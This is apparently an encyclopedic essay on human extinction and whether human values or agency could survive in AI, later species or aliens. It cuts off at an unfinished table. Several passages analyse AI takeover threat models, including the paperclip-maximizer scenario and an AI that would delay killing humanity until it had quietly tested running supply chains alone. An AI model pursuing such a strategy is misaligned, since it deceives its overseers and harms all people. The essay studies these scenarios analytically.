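# Non-human agents after human extinction: whether human values or agency would survive

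## What human extinction means and what might remain afterwards

Human extinction is the death of the last member of *Homo sapiens*, but other agents could still exist afterwards. The day after the last human died, machines in a data centre might still be allocating power, arranging their own repairs and working towards a goal that their builders gave them. Or the planet might have no tool-users for twenty million years, until a species descended from crows began to smelt copper. Whether either world would be better than an empty one, and whether anything of ours would carry on in it, depends on what a person thinks extinction takes away, and philosophers disagree a good deal about that.

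In the plainest sense, a species goes extinct when its last member dies, as happened with the dodo. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, starts with this definition and the dodo comparison, then questions the definition. A catastrophe could kill billions without causing human extinction, because people live across the globe and some of them depend very little on modern infrastructure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats the collapse of civilization and the extinction of the species as separate outcomes, either of which could happen without the other. Some philosophers use "humanity" to include machine descendants too, but most people who hear "human extinction" think of the species.

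An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing means to them, whether or not it feels anything, so a chess program that gives up a rook to force mate is an agent. A moral agent can act on moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, like someone who hands in a lost wallet because keeping it would be wrong. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, such as a newborn baby, who is not yet a moral agent.

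Consciousness is subjective experience. A person tasting coffee has it, and the cup presumably does not. The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, illustrates the idea with two outwardly identical worlds. In one, people write poetry and cheer for their teams. In the other, the same bodies make the same sounds and movements, but nobody feels anything. Philosophers call such bodies zombies. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from its usefulness. A friendship plausibly has some, while a banknote is valuable only for what it can buy. The philosopher Johann Frick, whose definition Finneron-Burns quotes, argues that humanity itself has final value, a claim that matters when something else takes humanity's place.

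### Dying out and being gone

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes two senses of "extinction". Going Extinct is the process, such as a plague, a war, or the long decline of a population that has stopped having children. Being Extinct is the condition that follows. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person can fear the pain of dying without dreading no longer existing, or can dread both.

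Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and for ever, from final extinction, in which the species also leaves no successor. In Torres's example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies. Torres counts this as terminal but not final, because the AI survives as a successor. Torres calls outcomes of this sort normative extinction, in which humans leave successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

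How much final extinction rules out depends on what counts as a successor. Torres at one point calls a successor anything that comes after us. On a narrower and more useful reading, a successor is a non-human agent that humans created or that descends from them. This excludes the copper-smelting crows and visitors from another star. Final extinction would then mean the end of our line, and the planet could still fill up with other agents later.

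### Three families of view

Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. They disagree about whether it would also be bad for other reasons.

Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only insofar as Going Extinct is bad, so an extinction that hurt nobody would not be bad. The utilitarian Jan Narveson held a view of this kind. He thought that nothing bad happens if everyone freely decides not to have children, even if the species ends as a result, and so nobody has a duty to keep it going. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong when it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four possible reasons for thinking extinction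 wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilization, it would bring pain or death to existing people, and it would traumatise them. She accepts only the last two, because only those harms fall on people who exist and can object.

On an equivalence view, an actual catastrophe can still be very bad. A war that killed eight billion people would be the worst war possible on any such view, since no war could kill more. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, adds that people who knew the whole species was ending might feel a despair that ordinary disasters don't cause. The hard case is one in which everyone dies instantly, without warning or pain. Followers of Epicurus, who taught that death is nothing to the one who dies, may find nothing bad in it, while equivalence theorists who think even a painless death harms its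 victim will call it terrible.

Further-loss views count the absence of humanity as a loss separate from any harm done in the process of going extinct. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* divides the reasons recent theorists give for this into the welfare of the people who would have lived and additional values tied to humanity's own existence, such as its final value. The welfare reason depends on the contested premise that adding happy people makes the world better. Someone who rejects that premise can still hold a further-loss view for other reasons, for instance because science would be left unfinished.

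Pro-extinctionist views hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. David Benatar, the best-known living defender of such a view, argues that existence contains both good pleasures and bad pains. When nobody exists, he argues, the absence of pain is good, while the absence of pleasure is not bad because nobody is there to miss it. Benatar accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and rejects a "killing-extinction". Most pro-extinctionists agree with him about killing, but they differ over how good an empty world would be. Simon Knutsson thinks it is the best possible world but does not call it good.

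Voluntary childlessness separates these positions more clearly than mass murder, which almost all their holders condemn. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone, by honest argument, that having children is wrong, so humanity dies out over 120 years. Narveson would see nothing to regret in this outcome, and Benatar would welcome it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though he saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy.

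Torres coined the three labels long after Sidgwick and Narveson wrote. People do not always fit under just one label. Torres, for example, prefers an equivalence view but admits some sympathy with arguments from each of the other two families.

### Peace, 99% dead and 100% dead

Derek Parfit's comparison from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows where equivalence and further-loss views disagree. Parfit asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Peace is plainly the best of these and total destruction the worst. He then asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99% war or between the 99% war and the 100% war.

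A war that killed 99% of the world's eight billion people would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and a war that killed everyone would cause 80 million more. If only deaths matter, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was by far the larger, because survivors of the first could have descendants. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasts another 10 million years, which is more than sixty thousand times the number alive now. If the absence of those lives counts as a loss, it far outweighs everything else in the calculation.

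Torres draws the disagreement as a curve of badness against the number of deaths. The curve rises steadily until the last person dies. It then levels off for an equivalence theorist, jumps for a further-loss theorist, and falls for a pro-extinctionist, because the suffering has stopped and no more will follow. In a 2025 podcast with the AMA Journal of Ethics, Torres rejects any jump between 99% and 100% of people dying and concludes that preventing extinction should not take strong priority over work on poverty, climate change or factory farming.

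If extinction involves a further loss beyond the deaths themselves, that loss occurs when recovery becomes impossible, which can be before the last person dies. Finneron-Burns describes a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, able to feed themselves and have children but unable to rebuild the population. Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of welfare in them, would prefer this to extinction as long as the survivors' lives were worth living, but she doubts that anyone who worries about extinction would take much comfort from it. Torres cites estimates ranging from 150 to 40,000 for the smallest number of people needed for enough genetic diversity to persist. Parfit's comparison works because the 1% who survive in it, some 80 million people, are far above that range.

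Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put the comparison to the public, with 80% dead instead of 99%. Of the 213 Britons in the control group who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the difference between 80% and 100% dead was the bigger one. The share was 47% in a group asked about a catastrophe that made people infertile instead of killing them, and 77% among participants who read that humanity, if it survived, would go on for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way. The shares were lower among Americans, at 19% in the control group and 67% with the utopian future, and infertility made no statistically clear difference.

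Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims of extinction and neglect the long term unless something draws their attention to it. That seems right, but it does not show that many people are total utilitarians who only need reminding of the future. The utopian version of the story also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so some of them may have been responding to that loss more than to the loss of future lives.

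Newer surveys have produced similar results. In those reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), about two thirds of American participants and seven in ten Chinese participants said that extinction within a century would be bad. Between 6.5% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Participants judged a painless extinction less bad than a painful one, but on average still bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a failed duty to future generations, and the pain of the dying. These results don't settle who is right, but they suggest that most people don't hold a pure equivalence view once they have thought about the matter for a few minutes.

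### What might remain

Billions of people will die in the coming century whether or not humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that extinction seems to differ from these deaths because nobody will outlive its victims. In his comparison, Parfit assumes that any survivors would be human. If machines or another species might carry on instead, it is no longer obvious what is lost when 100% of humans die, and the answer depends on which of four things a person hoped would survive.

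Human extinction means by definition that the species is gone, but humanity itself might remain. Mogensen describes a future with no human organisms in which billions of minds, originally copied from human brains, run on computers and have psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. Others care less about our kind than about human aims, such as ending disease or creating a just society, which an agent with no resemblance to us could take up. Mogensen also allows that someone might care mainly about which values govern the future, and not whether the bodies and minds in it resemble ours.

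The goods that humans value are distinct from human aims. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's list of them, which Torres quotes, includes beautiful singing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes. People often say "human values" without settling whether they mean the aims or the goods, but either could survive without the other. A machine might keep pursuing a human aim by filling the world with music that nobody hears. Friendship might survive among beings who had never heard of us and whose ambitions we could not understand. Finally, agency of any kind might remain, meaning only that something still pursues ends.

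Four imagined worlds pull these apart. No humans exist in any of them.

World 1 has no agents. Rocks, rivers and forests remain, and for a while so do bridges and paintings. Most human extinctions would leave some agents behind. Mogensen points out that a pandemic engineered to kill people would probably spare distantly related animals. Some animals are agents, such as a crow that bends a wire to reach food, because they choose means to an end. World 1 has no such animals and no human aims, so the only human goods left are those, if any, that need neither a maker nor an audience.

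World 2 has agents that feel nothing. They may be numerous and very capable, and they could have any aims. Examples include the paperclip-making AI, if it is not conscious, and a civilization of unfeeling machines that runs hospitals and proves theorems because humans once set it those tasks. Agency survives in World 2 and human aims can too, but friendship and enjoyment cannot if they require feeling. Philosophers disagree about whether these agents are moral patients. Mogensen reports that many think moral status requires the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience, which would exclude them, while others think preferences might be enough even without any experience.

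World 3 has conscious agents with unfamiliar aims. Some of what humans value may still exist there, since conscious beings can presumably enjoy things, but not because anyone meant to preserve it. Examples range from a planet of crows and octopuses to a galaxy of alien or artificial minds pursuing projects that make no sense to us.

World 4 has conscious agents with human aims. *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) discusses a similar case, in which the Earth becomes wholly uninhabitable for carbon-based life and silicon successors are created to inherit human-like cognition and orientation. If these successors were also conscious, they would carry on agency, human aims and probably most human goods. Whether humanity itself would survive in them depends on what "humanity" means.

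| World | Agency | Human aims | Goods humans value | Humanity itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no agents | Gone | Gone | At most those that need no maker or audience | Gone |
| 2: agents that feel nothing | Survives | May survive | Those that need no feeling | Species gone; the rest disputed |
| 3: conscious agents, unfamiliar aims | Survives | Gone | Some, by luck | Species gone; the rest disputed |
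| 4: conscious agents, human aims | Survives | Survive | Probably most | Species gone; the rest disputed |

An equivalence theorist would not count the absence of humans against any of the four worlds, although any suffering among the minds in World 3 would still matter. Further-loss theorists differ over a distinction that Fanciullo draws. Someone who regrets only the missing welfare could be content with a World 3 full of happy strangers, but someone who thinks humanity has final value may find a loss even in World 4. Mogensen quotes Benatar as preferring that there be "no more conscious life", and by that standard an empty planet is as good as one full of unfeeling machines. Other pro-extinctionists would be appalled by both. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* distinguishes those who want the species to die out with no successor from those who want it to make way for one, and anyone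 in the second group would see World 1 as the disaster to avoid.

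## Which non-human agents could outlast humanity

AI systems, some later species on Earth and visitors from another star could all pursue goals here long after humans die out. Only AI would be a successor in the sense used above, because humans would have made it, but it depends on people for nearly everything that keeps it running. Chimpanzees and crows don't depend on humans, and many would survive most events that could wipe out humanity, but their descendants may never learn to smelt copper. Extraterrestrials may be common or may not exist, and any that do exist are probably very far away.

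### Machines without people

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk at the evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone called a "self-sufficient AI population" in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. A model that writes software and proves theorems may be nowhere near this milestone, which also covers the whole industrial system that supports the model. The milestone also depends on deployment, since an AI's ability to run a power station doesn't help if people are still running all of them on the day they die.

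Without humans, robots would have to keep the power plants and transmission lines working, cool the data centres, and repair or replace everything that wears out, including themselves. To replace worn-out chips, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines and put up buildings to house the chips. Over longer periods, particular materials would run short and the robots would need substitutes. Cotra adds that they might have to prepare for geomagnetic storms, and for heat and pollution from their own factories.

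If everyone vanished tonight, the electricity would fail first, and most AI would probably stop running within days. Fossil-fuel power plants shut down within 24 hours without a continuous supply of fuel, according to National Geographic. The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* explains that how long power lasted elsewhere would depend on how long each plant can run unattended and how long it takes for enough plants to fail to bring down the whole grid. Data centres have backup generators, but these rely on diesel deliveries, and the pumps and fans that cool the chips need the same electricity.

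A data centre beside a hydroelectric dam might last longer, but its hardware would then become the limit. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, lasts five to seven years. Replacing one requires a global supply chain with only a few key firms at each step, and much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind.

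An AI wouldn't have to keep the whole system going, however. A capable AI could run without a grid on one computer wired to a solar panel, with a pair of robots to fetch parts. Each time a robot salvaged another chip and panel, the AI could run another copy of itself, and abandoned cities would hold millions of both. Such a colony could last for years, but it would have to learn to manufacture chips before the supply people had made ran out. Today's strongest models also need many chips each, and no robot can yet strip a building for parts and assemble another robot from them.

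In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%. A modern farm has far more machinery than a medieval one, but none of it would keep working without people. She calls the point at which the loss first falls below 100% "adequacy", when machines could barely keep production going on their own. She wouldn't be shocked to learn that AI research had already reached it. Adequacy in AI production, which includes all the mines, chip factories and power plants, is further off, and it is the threshold that matters for a world without people.

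Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving. Much of the gap comes from their different views of what is wrong with robots. Cotra suspects that the main problem is bad brains, which general progress in AI will fix. Lee thinks that the bodies are bad as well. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals when cut, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. He also recalls writing six years earlier about sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to be everywhere but still aren't.

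Cotra replies that firms have a strong financial incentive to train AI on chip engineers' unwritten knowledge, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. On the need for human hands, the history of remote control gives her some support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have used remotely operated arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used such machines for undersea construction and surgery. These uses show that crude hardware can do skilled work under a skilled controller. But human mechanics maintained those arms, so the example does less to answer Lee's worry about repair.

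Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers built only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing, because the machines can't yet do much useful work. Output has been doubling every six months. If robots became able to do most manual jobs and demand surged, both at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take time to build, and the world's supply of reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, currently limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

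Cotra guesses that sustaining current AI takes tens of millions of people. Even at the faster of those production rates, replacing those people with robots one for one would take until some years after 2030, though fewer robots could do the work if they ran around the clock. Manufacturing could therefore be fast enough for her ten-year forecast, but only if useful robots appear soon.

Binder is more confident about what happens once AI can do all the cognitive work that humans do, though he thinks current systems are not close to that point. Using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He adds that a few jobs only humans can do would hardly matter, because if people still had to handle one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But this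 assumes there are people to do those tasks. After an extinction, a chip factory that was 95% automated would make no chips, because nobody would be left to do the rest of the work. Lee expects automation to leave such gaps, with specialised machines doing 95 to 99% of a job and a person doing the remainder, such as carrying a box of parts across the room.

Whether AI outlasted humanity would therefore depend heavily on when humanity died out. A plague that killed everyone this winter would almost certainly end AI too. If Cotra is right, a plague in 2036 would probably leave machines that could carry on for centuries. An AI that killed everyone too early would also destroy itself, which AI Impacts compares to murder-suicide. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have reason to wait until it had tested its ability to run a supply chain alone, though humans might notice those tests. One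 reader objected that this argument overstates the AI's difficulties by ignoring obvious ways around them, and the argument doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals. Researchers writing in Scientific American counted the ability to carry on without people among four capabilities that an AI would need to cause extinction, since the killing would have to continue after society had collapsed.

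### A later species on Earth

Animals don't need a supply chain, and they have a long time left to evolve. Climate models suggest that land plants will last another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. Small mammals gave rise to humans in the 66 million years since the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs, so it might seem that something like us would evolve again with hundreds of millions of years to spare.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter gave a reason to doubt that intelligent life evolves on many planets. The Sun's total lifespan is about ten billion years, and humans appeared after about five. Evolution and nuclear fusion are unrelated, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to be so close. Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligent life typically took far less time to evolve than a star lasts, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it took about the same time,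 the match would be a coincidence. That left the possibility that it typically takes far longer. *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years*, an article by Carter's critics in The Space Review, illustrates this with a figure of perhaps trillions of years. On nearly all planets, the star would then die before intelligent life evolved. It would evolve on only a few, usually late in the star's life, and observers could only find themselves on one of those.

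Carter explained the difficulty by supposing that evolution has to pass through one or more hard steps. A hard step is one that intelligent observers cannot evolve without and that is, in the words of his later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), "against the odds within the allowed time". The hard steps later writers have most often proposed are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*.

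In the model, each step has a small chance of happening that stays the same from year to year, and the average wait for each step is τ. If the available time T is much shorter than τ, the chance that a given step happens in time is about T/τ, and the chance that all k steps happen is about (T/τ)^k. The steps also have to happen in the right order. Since all k! orders are equally likely, the chance of success is about (T/τ)^k / k!.

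Only some evolutionary steps would have to recur after human extinction, because life, oxygen and complex cells would still be here, and in most cases so would animals. Suppose the time available (T) is one billion years and a hard step takes ten billion years on average (τ). If one step must recur, the chance that it does so in time is about T/τ, or 10%. If two must recur, for instance because language and technology are each hard to evolve, the chance is about (T/τ)² / 2, or 0.5%.

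A rough estimate from an online discussion of extinction risk puts the chance that nothing human-like evolves within a billion years at about 1 in 10^79. It assumes that a chimpanzee-like animal takes an average of 5.5 million years to evolve into a human-like one, which is about how long ago our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A billion years contains about 182 such periods, which gives a chance of e^−182. The person who made the estimate said the true chance is higher because the model could be wrong.

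Both calculations assume that the event has a constant chance of happening each year. Their results differ because one uses an average wait of ten billion years and the other 5.5 million. The table gives the chance of success within a billion years for a range of average waits, without assuming that T is much shorter than τ.

| Average wait for each step | Chance if one step must recur | Chance if two steps must recur |
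|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million years | Almost exactly 100% | Almost exactly 100% |
| 100 million years | 99.995% | 99.95% |
| 1 billion years | 63% | 26% |
| 10 billion years | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 billion years | 1% | 0.005% |

The short wait is hard to defend because it comes from the only lineage we know succeeded, which makes success look easier than it may be. In Carter's model, if every hard step does happen within the window, each takes about the same share of the time on average, however improbable it was to begin with. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how hard a step was from how long it took. The estimate also counts only the time since our split from chimpanzees, which assumes that the difficult part of the evolution had already happened in apes. On Carter's picture, the wait for a human-like mind began when animals appeared, more than half a billion years ago, and ended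 at some point after that split.

The estimate of a ten-billion-year wait is also poorly supported. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that there may be no hard steps. The main evidence that a step was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, and they offer other explanations for that, including that evidence of other occurrences has been lost. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired light-harvesting structures about 100 million years ago, independently of the much older event that gave rise to plants and algae, and biologists know of only three such species. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have recognised their fossils.

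Another explanation for a step happening only once is that the first to take it kept everyone else out. The first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any rivals before the rivals had perfected the chemistry. Humans may have outcompeted Neanderthals in a similar way, though anthropologists still argue about it. Where humans are the ones blocking a step, another species could take it after we are gone. Bell's *Who Might Replace Us?* quotes the journalist Alan Weisman, who wonders whether baboons have had their potential held back because we were first out of the trees. Weisman also guesses that any creature that dug up our tools might advance faster.

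Mills and colleagues also offer an answer to Carter's puzzle about timing. People need more than half of today's oxygen level to live permanently in an atmosphere, and fire needs nearly 90% of it. Oxygen reliably reached such levels only around 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history had passed. Human-like life may therefore have appeared late because the planet couldn't support it earlier, and fairly soon once it could. The planet would still be able to support such life after human extinction.

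Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative to Carter's argument, not a refutation of it. They note that crows use tools, that wolves and dogs follow another animal's gaze, and that octopuses evolved high intelligence from an ancestor that was probably a tiny marine worm, so most of the components of human intelligence have evolved in other animals. But those components may not be the hard part. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) points to symbolic language and the genetic code as bottlenecks. If language is the hard part, crows' tool use tells us little about whether they will ever build cities. Evolution also doesn't reliably repeat itself after a catastrophe. Trilobites, for example, did not evolve again after they died out, as Noema's *The Earth After Humans* observes.

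The chance of another technological species is about 10% if its evolution requires a single hard step of ten billion years, and near-certain if it requires no hard steps. Giving these cases equal weight puts the chance at about 55%. That estimate mostly reflects ignorance about which case is right, but it represents that ignorance better than either 10% or near-certainty would.

### Visitors from elsewhere

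Hard steps, the improbable transitions needed for intelligence to evolve, could make a second intelligent species very unlikely on Earth and still leave the universe with many civilizations. Biologists have used the same mathematics since 1953 to describe cancer, which typically requires six or seven improbable mutations in one cell. Any one cell will almost certainly never have them all, but a body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer.

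Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, apply this reasoning to planets. They distinguish quiet civilizations from loud ones, which spread fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy. They call the loud civilizations in their model "grabby". They start from the observation that humans seem to have arrived oddly early. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, and if there are several hard steps, a longer-lived planet has a far better chance of producing advanced life. More than 99% of advanced life should therefore appear after today, unless there are very few hard steps and long-lived planets are unsuitable. They explain our earliness by proposing that loud civilizations are filling the universe and preventing others from arising where they settle, so any civilization that arises in empty space has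 to do so early.

They estimate that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our civilization would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see them because they travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, so they would arrive soon after their light did.

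If this is right, aliens would eventually settle most of the galaxies that humans might have settled, after a delay of perhaps a billion years. In the model, each civilization expands until it runs into another, so if nobody set out from Earth, neighbouring civilizations would keep expanding into the space humans would have occupied. The permanent loss from human extinction would be the difference between what humans would have done with those galaxies and what the aliens do with them, plus whatever is lost through the delay.

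The argument depends heavily on hard steps, so the criticism of Carter also applies to it. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), which develops a simpler model of expansion, says this criticism has reduced the influence of the grabby-aliens idea. Without hard steps, the time at which we appeared is less puzzling, and we lose the main reason to posit a deadline. But intelligent life should then be fairly common, which worsens the older puzzle of why nobody has reached us already. Even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, a hundredth of its age.

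*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space with very little visible sign, so our failure to see an expansion is weak evidence that none is happening. The absence of galaxies visibly rebuilt to capture their energy would still suggest that the most conspicuous civilizations are rare. Hanson and colleagues consider a version of their model in which the signs of expansion are subtle, and suggest that astronomers look for long circular arcs in the sky at the edges of alien regions.

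No one can reliably estimate the probability that aliens will take humanity's place. Under the main models it is a real possibility, but so far in the future that a later species on Earth would have plenty of time to replace humanity first.

### When replacement makes extinction less bad

*Futures sustainability* (Tonn, 2007) gives a test for whether human extinction would make it more likely that some intelligent species lasts. Let H be the chance that humanity avoids extinction in the long run, R the chance that intelligent life evolves again if humanity dies out, and S the chance that the new species lasts. Someone who cares mainly that an intelligent species lasts would have reason to prefer human extinction only if R × S is greater than H.

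If R is 10%, from the single hard step above, and S is 50%, their product is 5%, so starting again looks better only if humanity's own chance is under 5%. If two hard steps must recur, the product falls to 0.25%. If re-evolution is almost certain, it rises to nearly 50%, and someone pessimistic about humanity could well prefer starting again. If the new species is no better at surviving than we are, starting again is never the better option, because S then equals H and multiplying it by R can only make it smaller. Tonn concludes that humans are the best hope for life on Earth.

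The test favours extinction too much, because another species might still evolve if humanity survives for now and dies out later. Suppose H is 3% and R × S is 5%, so that Tonn's inequality favours extinction. If a later human extinction left the animals as well placed as an early one, keeping humanity would give a total chance of 3% plus 97% of 5%, or nearly 8%. Extinction now would give a better chance only if humanity, by surviving longer, was likely to cut its successors' chance from 5% to about 2% or less.

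Tonn's comparison also treats all lasting species as equally good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz drop that assumption in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* and judge the future by the welfare of everyone in it. They first assume that the universe would stay empty without humanity, then consider what changes if another species, aliens or a runaway AI would spread instead. In that case, a human future should be compared with the future those agents would create. We can only guess whether they would be kinder than humans. But the values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend in part on human brains and culture, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect human descendants to share more of those values than non-human agents would.

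The chance that others would expand into space if humanity died out can change whether a pessimist should prefer extinction. In the paper's example, Ana thinks that human expansion into space would do more harm than good, while Chris thinks the opposite. To use invented numbers, Ana rates human expansion at −10, expansion by others at −15 and an empty universe at 0. If the universe would stay empty without us, she should prefer extinction by 10 points. If there is a 40% chance that others would expand instead, extinction is worth −6 and her preference shrinks to 4 points. At 80%, extinction is worth −12 and she should want humanity to survive. Chris rates human expansion at +10. If he rates expansion by others at +5, a 40% chance of it lowers the advantage of human survival from 10 to 8. If he rates it at −5, the same chance raises the advantage to 12.

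Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that someone torn evenly between optimism and pessimism about humanity's future should put more weight on preventing extinction. The argument works only if that person thinks the non-human agents that outlast humanity would be worse than humans. Someone whose pessimism comes from something specific to humans, such as factory farming, might reasonably expect those agents to be better.

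### What an expanding AI would displace

An AI that feels nothing, takes over the Earth and spreads outwards would produce a World 2. Suppose this AI has no moral value, good or bad. It could still be worse than an Earth with no civilization, because a new civilization might evolve on that Earth. Given the 55% chance of re-evolution from above and a 50% chance that the new species lasts, the chance of a lasting civilization there is about 27%, not counting aliens. If such a civilization would be worth 100, the abandoned Earth is worth about 27 in expectation. The AI would reduce that to zero if it used up the land and sunlight that other life needs, or if it tolerated no rivals. It would displace more as it spread, and in the model of Hanson and colleagues it could keep other civilizations from arising across millions of galaxies.

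The same reasoning can favour the AI. If the civilizations it displaced would have contained more misery than happiness, a lifeless expansion would be better, and a pro-extinctionist might welcome it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the AI might also create vast numbers of digital minds as tools without caring how they fare, so the AI's own value may not be zero either.

The cause of human extinction also determines which animals would survive to evolve a new civilization. A virus that infected only humans would spare chimpanzees, baboons and crows. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs would leave almost no land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms, so apes would die out too, and a new civilization would have to evolve from animals the size of a cat or smaller. On the optimistic view, this would add a delay of tens of millions of years, and the Earth will stay habitable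 for long enough to allow it. On Carter's view, it might add a second hard step and cut a 10% chance of a new civilization to 0.5%. A catastrophe that left only simple life could add a third hard step, the evolution of animals, and reduce the chance to about 1 in 6,000. Two disasters that were equally likely to kill every human could therefore differ greatly in how likely they were to end civilization on Earth permanently.

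AI could fall at either end of this range. An AI that killed everyone next year and then shut down for lack of diesel would leave the planet to the chimpanzees, much as the virus would, but one that could mine the quartz for its own chips might prevent them from ever taking over.

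## Whether a non-human successor would count as humanity surviving

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". On this influential definition, humanity would not go extinct if an AI killed every human and kept running, because the AI would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. Bostrom wanted to include descendants who had changed so much that they no longer belonged to our species, a change he thinks might be very good. But a definition broad enough to include them can easily include the AI too, which was not his aim, and philosophers disagree about how to exclude it.

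### Definitions of humanity and an AI that kills everyone

Under the plain definition, humanity ends when the last *Homo sapiens* dies, regardless of what machines do afterward. Scientists also call other species in the genus *Homo*, such as *Homo erectus*, human, but they all died out long ago, so including them makes no difference today.

Bostrom sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species captures what we have reason to value. It would not be a catastrophe just because our distant descendants could no longer interbreed with people like us. Torres combines Bostrom's definition of humanity with a minimal account of extinction, on which humanity has gone extinct if examples of it existed at one time and none exist at some later time. Under that definition, a superintelligent AI that wiped out our species would itself be an example of humanity, so humanity would still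 exist.

The definition also covers agents that have no connection to us. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post written for Convergence Analysis, points out that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after we die out. The copper-smelting crows would then count as humanity, even though they appeared twenty million years after humans vanished. The post instead refers to humanity "or its descendants". Bostrom hasn't always used such a wide definition. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* quotes a 2002 paper in which he wrote of danger to "humankind as a whole", and takes him to mean the species.

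The philosopher Toby Ord, in a passage of *The Precipice* (2020) that Finneron-Burns quotes, says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we somehow give rise to new moral agents, he wants "humanity" to include them. The crows would not count, since we wouldn't have given rise to them. The AI would count only if it could respond to moral reasons. A machine that can only calculate how to get more paperclips can't do that, so humanity would end if it killed everyone. A machine that understood why murder is wrong and killed everyone anyway would be a moral agent, as human murderers are, so humanity would continue in it, which is odd because it is the guiltier of the two machines.

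Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. An AI that could suffer and enjoy things as we do might qualify, if "descendants" includes things people built. The paperclip maker probably wouldn't if it feels nothing. Torres remarks that if the AI did qualify, its killing of our whole species would be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone.

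The table gives the result of each definition once every human is dead.

| Definition of humanity | An unfeeling AI that can't act on moral reasons | A conscious AI that knows murder is wrong | Crows that learn to smelt copper |
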